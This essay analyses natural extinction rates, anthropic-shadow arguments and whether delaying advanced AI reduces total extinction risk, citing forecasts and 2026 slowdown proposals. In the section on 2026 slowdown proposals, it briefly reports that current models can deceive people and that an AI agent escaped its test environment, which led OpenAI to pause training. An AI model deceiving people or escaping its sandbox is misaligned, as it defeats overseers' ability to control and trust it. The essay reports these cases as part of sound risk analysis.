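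Some modern conditions, however, make people more vulnerable to natural hazards. Billions of people depend on electricity, fuel and food from distant places, and relatively few could feed themselves without them. A powerful solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraph systems in 1859 would not have harmed people in the Stone Age, but today it could cut off electricity over large areas. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a country might mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

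ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the bound of 1 in 870,000 ignores such interactions between natural hazards and fragile modern systems. This is a strong objection to applying the bound to the collapse of civilisation, which is only a few thousand years old, but a weaker one to applying it to extinction. A failure of power and trade could kill a great many people, but it would not by itself kill subsistence farmers, herders and fishers who depend little on either.

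Humans are now more numerous and more widespread than our ancestors were, which probably outweighs our new weaknesses to asteroids, volcanoes and climate. The natural extinction rate from these causes should therefore be lower now than it was for our ancestors. Disease is the main exception, because medicine has made it less deadly but travel has made it spread faster, and nobody has shown which effect is larger for the worst pandemics.

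## Whether survivors can trust their own survival record

Anyone who studies the history of their own species will find that it survived, however great the danger was, because an extinct species has no members left to study its past. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only histories that produced observers. Because of it, long survival may be weaker evidence of a low natural extinction rate than it seems.

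Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that humans could evolve only after 10 million years without an asteroid impact. Every human scientist would then find such a period in the past, however often asteroids usually struck.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect makes people underestimate natural dangers. The shadow consists of catastrophes too severe and too recent for anyone to be here to discover them. If a 100 km asteroid had hit the Earth in the past million years, for example, nobody would be here to find the crater.

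Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe. It happens with probability P during some period, and if it happens, humans survive with probability Q. Among people alive at the end of the period, the chance of having the catastrophe in their past is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues use Toba as an example. They suppose that an eruption of that size has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which 50, or 1 in 11, had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times as high as the share of planets with people that had one.

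The gap widens as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If only 1% of populations survived, the factor would be 50.5. If nobody ever survived, no observer would find such an event in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we could learn nothing from the historical record about how often it happens.

A 10% chance of survival is far too low for the actual Toba eruption, given how mild its effects were in East Africa. At a 99% chance of survival, the factor is only 1.005. The shadow therefore matters mainly for disasters that kill nearly everyone.

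### How long does it take to produce a scientist?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how much this bias could weaken their bounds. They assume that after *Homo sapiens* appeared, it had to reach a further stage, such as language, writing or science, before anyone could study the survival record. Their four models make different assumptions about the wait:

- A single chance event is equally likely in every year. It could be a mutation that made complex language possible.
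- A single chance event becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Several chance events have to happen in order.
- The wait is always the same length, with no element of chance.

Suppose the single chance event takes a million years on average, but the extinction rate is so high that a species typically lasts only 1,000 years. Almost every such species dies out before it produces a scientist. In the rare exceptions, the event comes unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would look back on a past of about that length. If two events were needed, the typical past would be about 2,000 years, which is still far less than 200,000.

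A long past is therefore evidence of a low extinction rate even for people who had to survive in order to look. In the first model, if the event is extremely slow, the relative likelihood of an extinction rate μ after t years is (1 + μt) × exp(−μt) instead of exp(−μt). The extra factor grows much more slowly than the exponential shrinks, so it makes little difference. At most, the bound of 1 in 87,000 per year weakens to roughly 1 in 50,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

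A fixed wait for science is the exception, because it rules out early scientists. If science always took 195,000 years to appear, only the last 5,000 years of our survival record would count as evidence. An extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year would then have a relative likelihood of 61%, instead of about 2 in a billion.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model as too rigid. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year and science always took 200,000 years, they put humanity's chance of surviving that long at 1 in 200 million. (Their formula gives closer to 1 in 500 million.) Anyone who thinks we survived against such odds has to explain why science could not have started early instead. Science within 10,000 years of the first modern humans sounds very unlikely, but putting the odds below 1 in 200 million would be overconfident.

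A long chain of chance events behaves much like a fixed wait, because the short and long waits between events average out. For a 200,000-year survival record to be typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, the model must include about 16 successive events. The chance of science emerging within 100,000 years is then less than 0.02%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is too low, because human development was uneven. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

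That comparison is weak evidence, because making art is very different from dating fossils, and starting to make art early did not lead people to date fossils early. It is hard to believe that the wait is exactly fixed, but it may be fairly predictable.

### Two effects that cancel

The length of the wait may not matter. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the survival record needs no correction, because our survival is evidence about the danger.

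In one of Thomas's examples, Jacob flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. His dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but this time it stays quiet. If Jacob had not counted the heads, the silence would suggest that there were few. Since he has counted them, the silence adds no information, and his best estimate of the coin's bias is still the share of flips that landed heads. The heads represent eruptions, and the barks represent fatal ones.

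Unlike a fatal eruption, a bark does not kill Jacob, so Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and is in no danger from the Earth's volcanoes. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, but both now know how many eruptions there were and that none was fatal. Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate, because it should depend on the evidence they have, not the evidence they might have had.

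Suppose people know of one eruption in 11 million years, and they had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The chance of an eruption per million years could be 1 in 11, which matches the record, or 1 in 2, which is higher by the factor of 5.5.

- Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
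- Surviving all 11 million years is about 280 times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 11.

The combined evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, exactly as it would if eruptions were harmless. Thomas accuses Ćirković and colleagues of base-rate neglect because they count the first effect but not the second.

*Anthropic Shadow* also contains a more general model, which supports Thomas. In it, a disaster strikes in each of N periods with probability α and is lethal with probability β. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is proportional to

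α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

The part that contains α is the same as for coin flips, and it is highest when α equals k/N, the observed frequency. The lethality of the disasters does not affect that estimate.

Thomas makes the same criticism of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Their corrected calculation takes as given that humans survived long enough to become scientists, so it ignores the evidence that their survival provides. Including that evidence restores the original bounds, even if the time humans needed to develop science was fixed.

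### Assumptions that bring the shadow back

The two effects cancel only if people may treat their own existence as evidence. Some people doubt this, since nobody could have observed their own absence. Toby Crisford's essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* tests this doubt with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. If survival were no evidence, the player would have no reason to prefer either gun. It would be strange to call survival uninformative when it is such a good guide to which gun to use next.

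The anthropic shadow is more likely to hold if there are very many inhabited planets. Some of them will then survive for a long time however dangerous planets are, so it is no surprise that people like us exist. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) finds a similar result for the origin of life. An outsider who examines one planet and finds life there should raise their estimate of how easily life arises. But under one of the rules the paper considers for inhabitants, finding life on their own planet gives them no evidence about how easily life arises when the number of planets is very large.

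Philosophers disagree about which rule people should use to reason about their own place in the world. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) describe two well-known rules in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from a group of observers, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they should give more weight to theories that make their own existence more likely, which tend to be theories with many observers.

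Crisford finds that the anthropic shadow appears under the self-sampling assumption only if there are many planets and the reference class includes only observers at the same point in their planet's history as us. If the class also includes people who lived earlier, our late date is evidence that planets often last this long, which cancels the shadow.

A wide reference class also has a drawback, because it leads to the doomsday argument. According to this argument, if humanity were going to last for a very long time, most people would live far in the future and it would be surprising to find ourselves so early, so extinction is probably closer than we think. Crisford treats this as a separate problem from the anthropic shadow. The self-indication assumption removes both problems, but it has the awkward consequence of making people very confident that the universe is crowded before they have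 looked.

The narrow class is hard to justify. Crisford asks whether "the same point in history" means 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, 3.7 billion years after life begins or 100,000 years after language appears. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does not affect the important conclusions if the class is large enough. This counts against a result that depends on a very small class. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that problems of this kind arise for any set of things that people select in an uncertain way, so observers need no special rules.

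Thomas tries to avoid the dispute. On this view, people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to the known chances. They can leave open what someone with no idea who or where they are should believe. Otherwise, even a coin flip would need special treatment if its result affected how many people will ever live. Thomas accepts that this is controversial.

The critics have the stronger argument, because the shadow depends on an odd choice of reference class and leads to bad decisions in the game with two guns. The dispute also has little effect on estimates of the natural extinction rate. Someone who still believes in the shadow can use the corrected bounds, which are weaker by less than a factor of two unless the time needed for science to develop was almost fixed.

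### Evidence from beyond our own past

Another way to deal with the bias is to use evidence that does not depend on our ancestors' luck. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the time of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose events that permanently sterilise whole regions of space hit a given region every τ years on average. The chance that a region escapes for t years is then exp(−t/τ). If such events were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was sterilised.

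Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with an estimate of when habitable planets formed. If sterilising events came every 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. If the interval were 1.1 billion years, the share would fall to 0.1%. They conclude that the true rate is at most about one per billion years.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that most catastrophes cannot harm a planet before it exists. For example, an asteroid that passed through this part of space 8 billion years ago could not have harmed the Earth. If the danger starts only when a planet forms, planets that formed early and late have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers. Kent therefore concludes that the danger cannot be inferred from the formation date.

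Kent withdrew the comment within days. Tegmark and Bostrom thank him and others for spotting loopholes, and their extended paper relies on the Earth's late formation mainly for vacuum decay. In this hypothetical event, empty space changes to a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. It would also stop new planets from forming, so Kent's objection does not apply. For other exotic disasters, such as a planet collapsing into a black hole, Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the other planets in our solar system still exist, as do many stars more than 10 billion years old.

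Thomas thinks reasoning from the Earth's age is unnecessary even for vacuum decay. Our region's survival for 13.7 billion years gives a minimum interval of about 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, a tighter bound than 2.5 billion. Both bounds cover only events that permanently end all life on a planet. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did not, so the bounds are little help with disasters that would kill every human but spare other species.

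The Moon is more useful for studying asteroid impacts, because it has very little erosion to wear craters away and a large impact there would not have stopped humans from evolving. But Ćirković and colleagues report that scientists cannot yet date large numbers of lunar craters precisely, and that most of the big ones come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago. Astronomers can better estimate the present danger by using telescopes to count the asteroids that come near the Earth. They can likewise estimate the rate of exploding stars by watching other galaxies.

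No comparable outside record exists for supervolcanoes, but other animals provide a partial check. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite genetic evidence that most great apes had no bottleneck around the time of Toba. The possible exceptions are eastern chimpanzees and the orangutans of Sumatra, the island where Toba erupted. Humans could have survived even if gorillas had died out, so the gorillas' history is less subject to the bias than our own. The long-term extinction rates of other mammals are useful for the same reason.

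### What near misses would show

Survivors can't find a disaster in their past that wiped them out, but they can find ones that nearly did. Asteroids, eruptions and epidemics vary in severity, so if they often wiped out species, they should also have caused many narrow escapes.

Suppose the natural extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, far above the bounds, and all of it came from sudden, independent disasters. How many narrow escapes survivors should expect depends on what fraction of these disasters are fatal. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from a published study.

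| Share of such disasters that are fatal | Narrow escapes expected in 200,000 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 90% | 2.2 | 11% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

These numbers do not depend on how anyone treats their own existence as evidence. If disasters are independent, the absence of a fatal one does not change the expected number of nonfatal ones, so Jack and Jill would expect to find the same number of narrow escapes.

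Ćirković and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the Toba eruption had conceivably reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, and called it perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened. Many such events in our past would suggest a high natural extinction rate, even though we survived them. But Toba probably didn't bring humanity close to extinction, and the evidence for a population crash 930,000 years ago is weak. The lack of any well-supported near-extinction is therefore a further reason to think the natural rate is low, unless nearly all disasters that severe kill everyone.

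Genetic methods can miss a brief crash, so one or two may have gone undetected, but twenty would be much harder to miss. If the effective population size fell to 50 and then grew by 0.8% a year, the population would lose about 5% of its heterozygosity. Twenty such crashes in 200,000 years would reduce the effective size over that period to less than 4,000, well below the long-term estimates of 10,000 to 20,000 from human DNA.

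## What a delay of AI costs in extinction risk

If natural disasters have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of ending humanity each year, delaying advanced AI by a few years adds very little risk from them. But a delay also prolongs humanity's exposure to nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which may be much more dangerous. It reduces the total risk of extinction only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than it raises the risk from these other dangers.

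### What "slowing down" means in 2026

Most current proposals would slow AI by weeks or years, not decades. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They say that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow them all together.

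Two months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study such behaviour.

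Anthropic and OpenAI both went further on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that include speed limits on using AI to improve itself, and announces that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls this delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

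OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under their proposal, as described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that did not.

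A limit of this kind might delay the most advanced AI by a few months if safety research went well, or by decades if the research stalled. The calculations below mostly use ten years, which is longer than Anthropic's delay or the year or two that Amodei hopes for, so they are a severe test of whether waiting is too dangerous.

### When waiting pays

A simple model captures the basic trade-off. Suppose humanity launches a superintelligent AI once. If the launch goes well, the AI protects people from all other dangers, and if it goes badly, everyone dies. Let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives until year t without the AI, and p(t) the chance that a launch in that year goes well. Then

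chance of a good outcome = S(t) × p(t)

Each year of waiting lowers S and, if researchers use the time well, raises p. With a background extinction rate of r per year, S × p changes at a rate of S × (p′ − r × p), where p′ is the yearly rise in p. So waiting increases S × p as long as p′/p, the proportional growth in the chance of a good launch, is greater than r.

For example, suppose a launch today has a 90% chance of going well and another year of research would raise this to 91%. The chance of success grows by 1.1% in proportional terms, so waiting is better unless other dangers have more than about a 1.1% chance of ending humanity that year.

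Safety research will probably bring smaller gains as AI risk falls, so at some point waiting stops being worthwhile. If AI risk shrinks at a constant proportional rate k and the background extinction rate is r, that happens when AI risk reaches r/(r + k). With a background rate of 0.1% per year and AI risk shrinking by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until AI risk is down to about 1%, which takes about 23 years starting from 10%. With a background rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, it is worthwhile for nearly 70 years, until AI risk is about 0.01%.

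The speed of safety research matters just as much. If AI risk shrinks by only 1% a year and the background rate is 0.1%, the best time to launch is in less than ten years, when AI risk is still about 9%. Waiting longer would add more risk from other dangers than it would remove from AI.

The model also implies that people should launch eventually, however dangerous AI is, as long as the background rate never falls towards zero. At a constant extinction rate, humanity dies out sooner or later, so even a small chance of escaping that is better than none. But it can be worth waiting a very long time first. If a launch now has a 90% chance of going well and the background rate is 1 in 87,000 per year, it would be worth waiting up to about 9,200 years to make AI perfectly safe.

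Governments may be less patient than this. One that fears being destroyed in a war might put its yearly risk of destruction at 1%, and by the same formula it would launch when AI risk was still about 9%. A new safety technique that cut AI risk from 12% to 8% could then backfire, because the government might launch at once, although humanity would be better off waiting for the risk to fall further.

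The model treats all good outcomes as equally good and leaves out disasters short of extinction. It also does not count the people now alive who would die of ageing or disease during the delay, which is a separate harm.

### The cost at natural rates

If the launch has a 10% chance of ending in extinction, the cost of a ten-year delay at different natural extinction rates is:

| Natural extinction rate per year | Chance of extinction in ten years | Cut in AI risk needed to break even (percentage points) |
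|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.07% | 0.06 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.011% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.0011% | 0.001 |

The cut in AI risk can be slightly smaller than the added natural risk and still offset it, because AI might have killed everyone anyway. An asteroid that strikes before the AI launch removes only a 90% chance of a good outcome.

The top row uses a rate at which our species would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving this long, so it almost certainly overstates the danger. Even at that rate, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts AI risk from 10% to just below 9.94%. At the middle rate, a six-week delay adds about a 1 in 750,000 chance of extinction. If two years of work cut AI risk from 10% to 8%, that reduction would be nearly a thousand times what is needed to break even.

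These estimates are still too high, because they should count only the risk that AI would have removed. If a friendly superintelligence could prevent half of all natural extinctions, delaying it would add only half the estimated risk. It would also need time to build its defences, so people would remain exposed for a while after the launch. People can also protect themselves to some extent without it. For example, astronomers could keep looking for dangerous asteroids during a pause in AI.

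*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, by Stephen McAleese, reaches the same conclusion about natural risk. McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. By Ord's estimate, a year's delay adds only 0.0001% of natural risk. If natural hazards were the only other danger, delay would still reduce the total risk even if research helped a thousand times less than McAleese guesses.

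### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Human activities other than AI also pose risks, and most people who have estimated these risks think they are greater than those from natural hazards. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30, about 330 times the estimate for all natural hazards except disease. Ord's estimate for nuclear war was 1 in 1,000.

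Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They made predictions, argued about most of them in teams and revised them. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median estimates with Ord's. The last column adds the medians of the tournament's specialists in each subject.

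| Cause | Ord, by 2120 | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Specialists, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1.01%, including natural diseases |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural hazards except disease | 0.01% | 0.0043% | not listed |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | not listed |

The columns measure slightly different outcomes. Ord's figures include a permanent collapse of civilisation, while the tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction, even though some of the populations described earlier lasted for thousands of years with fewer than that.

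The specialists' estimate for disease is especially uncertain. Williams and the institute note that it comes from only seven people and that the organisers recruited some of the experts through groups already concerned about existential risk. The superforecasters have a better record, but it comes from questions about the next few months or years, and nobody knows whether they can forecast as well out to 2100.

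Specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about whether a nuclear catastrophe would kill everyone than about whether one would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that specialists gave a nuclear catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people twice the probability that superforecasters did, and gave extinction about seven times the probability. The institute suggests that they disagreed about nuclear winter, a long period of cold caused by smoke from burning cities. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Forecasters also noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, leaving survivors on remote Pacific islands and elsewhere.

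Other published estimates of the probability that nuclear war will cause extinction or a similar catastrophe this century range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300. Counting the close calls during the Cold War does not show which estimate is right, because forecasters disagree about which incidents to include and how likely each was to lead to war. Researchers face the same problem when they try to estimate an extinction rate from ancient bottlenecks.

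More recent forecasts don't clearly favour either side. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with about three percentage points from AI and about two from everything else. In February 2026, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major outbreak before 2030. This includes outbreaks of animal and plant diseases, and nearly all the outbreaks it covers would fall far short of extinction.

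### How human-made risks change the answer

Spread evenly over time, Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to about 1 in 1,450 per year, which is 60 times the cautious natural rate of 1 in 87,000. The superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war is about 1 in 105,000 per year. This is below the cautious natural rate but 17 times their own estimate for natural hazards.

People who think AI is very dangerous tend to think other technologies are dangerous too, so it is fairest to pair each group's estimate of background risk with its own estimate of AI risk. The table shows how much a ten-year delay would have to achieve for each group. These are illustrative calculations, not published results.

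| Source of the estimates | Yearly risk from causes other than AI | Cost of a ten-year delay | AI risk | Cut in AI risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 12,500 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Tournament specialists | 1 in 5,000 | 0.20% | 6% | 0.19 |
| Metaculus | 1 in 3,700 | 0.27% | 3% | 0.26 |
| Ord | 1 in 1,450 | 0.69% | 10% | 0.62 |

For the superforecasters and specialists, the AI risk is their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI as capable as people arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' background risk is their total minus their estimate for AI. This may be too high, because the causes they assessed separately account for only about a seventh of it. The specialists' background risk covers only nuclear war and disease.

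The extinction risk from a delay is now between 7 and 60 times as high as it would be at the natural rate of 1 in 87,000. But every group should still favour a ten-year delay if it would remove a tenth of the risk from AI. On Ord's figures, such a delay would reduce that risk from 10% to 9%, and a reduction to 9.38% would be enough to justify it.

The case for delay is weaker if AI is fairly safe but other technologies are very dangerous. With Ord's background risk and an AI risk of 1%, a ten-year delay would have to remove about two thirds of the AI risk to offset the background risk in those years. Safety research might achieve that in that time, but a cut that large is much less certain than a cut of a tenth.

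An AI risk of 10% is within the range that researchers give. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gives more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% with no time limit. Researchers who speak publicly about extinction may be more worried than their colleagues.

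### Does AI increase the other dangers?

The calculations so far treat background risk as independent of AI, but AI may increase it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that rapid technological progress driven by AI could give people more destructive weapons or make them more likely to use the ones they have. It describes engineered diseases that spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone they infect. According to the paper, a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's arsenals, but would be much more likely if they were orders of magnitude larger.

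In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the institute's summary, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the median expert thought certain advances in AI would raise the yearly chance from 0.3% to 1.5%. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that safeguards on AI models and checks on people who order synthetic DNA would together bring the risk back close to its original level.

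An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is very far from extinction, and nobody knows whether the chance of the worst epidemics would also rise fivefold. But if AI does increase these risks, a pause that begins before AI reaches the dangerous level would keep the background risk low for longer, and governments could use the time to set up checks on DNA orders.

A pause that begins after people already have dangerous models is less attractive, because it would not take those models away and would hold back more advanced AI that might detect new diseases or design vaccines. Humanity would be unusually vulnerable during such a pause. The best response might be to restrict the AI abilities that help attackers while continuing to develop those that help defenders, though many biological skills are useful to both.

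### How a pause could make AI more dangerous

A pause could also increase the risk from AI itself. One worry is a hardware overhang, a build-up of computing power not yet used to train more capable AI. Factories would go on making chips during a pause in training. When the pause ended, companies could make a much larger jump in ability than usual, leaving researchers less time to study models of intermediate ability. Limits on chips as well as training would reduce this problem. Whether the added risk from the jump would outweigh the benefit of safety research done during the pause depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have.

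The other worry is that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. Suppose AI has an 8% chance of killing everyone if a careful developer builds it first and a 15% chance if a careless one does. If the careless developer has a 20% chance of being first, the total risk is 9.4%. If a pause by the careful developer raises that chance to 50%, the total risk rises to 11.5%. This increase of 2.1 percentage points is more than 180 times the natural extinction risk over a ten-year delay, assuming a natural rate of 1 in 87,000 per year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a pause's effect on who builds AI first could easily matter more than the risk from asteroids and volcanoes.

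Anthropic has made a similar argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's view that a pause by one company would mainly change who led. Amodei also rejects a complete stop because it might allow authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they would probably lose their lead if they alone paused for long.

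These companies have a commercial interest in not pausing alone, but that does not make their argument wrong. The argument favors a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can check, and Constantin reports that OpenAI asks for shared rules for the same reason. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies have accepted short delays on their own, but neither has offered to stop for years while others continue.

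### The order in which technologies arrive

McAleese thinks the best argument for building superintelligent AI sooner is that it could protect people from other dangerous inventions. Nuclear war and asteroids are state risks, which build up year by year. Synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology may instead bring transition risks of their own. In that case, whether AI arrives before or after the other technology matters more than how long AI is delayed.

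Suppose that in 15 years a new biological technology will bring a 3% risk of extinction, which a well-behaved superintelligent AI could prevent. Delaying AI from year 5 to year 14 would add none of this risk, but delaying it from year 14 to year 16 would add the full 3%. An estimate that assumes a constant yearly risk misses this jump, so it can understate how much risk a long delay adds.

However, the other technology may depend on AI. If AI speeds up biology, delaying AI also delays the dangerous invention, and the two may still arrive in the same order. McAleese's argument is strongest for technologies that would advance at about the same speed without AI.

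McAleese concludes that delaying AI tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and tends to increase it otherwise. This is broadly right, but comparing total risks can mislead because the effect of delay also depends on how quickly AI risk falls, as in the model of S and p. Even if AI were the greatest danger of all, delay would be harmful if nobody could make AI safer.

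### Is faster growth safer?

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make a more general case for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They suppose that the yearly risk of a human-made catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. Civilisation has to pass through every level of technology, and the longer it spends at each level, the more risk it accumulates there. Fifty years at a 0.1% yearly risk adds up to a total risk of about 5%, and passing through the same period twice as fast reduces that to about 2.5%.

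In this model, a civilisation that stagnates eventually ends, because any constant risk of catastrophe makes one certain over time. A growing civilisation can survive if later technologies make the world steadily safer. If they don't, catastrophe is certain at any rate of growth, so faster growth doesn't reduce the chance of long-term survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that concern for survival should usually be a reason to speed up technological development.

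They also explain why the world might become safer. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution do. But their model assumes a planner who weighs consumption against safety for all of society. *Pacing the Frontier* describes competing companies and countries that find it hard to slow down even when they see a reason to.

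The simple argument also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, risk at time t is A × x, where technology A grows as (1 + t)^k and x, which reflects safety measures, falls as 1/(1 + t)². Faster technology growth lowers the chance of survival here because safety measures don't speed up with it. If k is below 1, the total risk over all time is 1/(1 − k), and the chance of surviving forever is exp(−1/(1 − k)). That chance is 13.5% when k is 0.5, 0.7% when k is 0.8, and zero when k is 1 or above.

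Delaying the most powerful AI while safety research continues is the opposite of this unbalanced acceleration, so the general argument for growth gives little reason to oppose such a delay. That argument is stronger against stopping all technological progress.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat transition risk separately, and the effect of speed on it is uncertain. If a dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever people do it, doing it sooner does not change the chance of disaster, and never doing it avoids the danger. If preparation makes the experiment safer, people have a reason to wait. Launching superintelligent AI looks more like such an experiment than like a long period of exposure to danger.

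They leave natural extinction out of their models and note that including technology's power to prevent it would strengthen their conclusion. It would do so only slightly, because at the rate they cite, 1 in 870,000 per year, a century of delay adds about a 0.01% chance of extinction.

### How much future is at stake?

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that reducing extinction risk matters far more than developing technology quickly. If humanity could one day settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of people, every year of delay loses lives those people could have lived. But the usable future may last billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of it, while extinction loses all of it. On this reasoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

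This figure includes only the lives lost through delay, not the risk of extinction during the delay. Even at a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 per year, humanity would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving for 10 million years. In the model of S and p, raising the chance of a good launch from 90% to 91% justifies a delay of up to about 9,600 years at that rate, 960 years at 1 in 87,000, and 16 years with Ord's estimates for all risks except AI. Background risk therefore limits the worthwhile delay far more than lost time does. Bostrom's main point still holds, because 16 years is far longer than the delays in most current proposals.

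Bostrom's argument also depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Someone who holds a person-affecting view cares only about people who exist, and would judge a delay mainly by how it affects them.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but doubts that there will be so many of them. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines a later scenario of Bostrom's in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. Humanity would need an extinction risk below about 2 in a million per century to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Ord's estimate of the risk from natural hazards alone is 50 times that. So such a long future is plausible only if people greatly reduce natural risk as well as the risks they have created.

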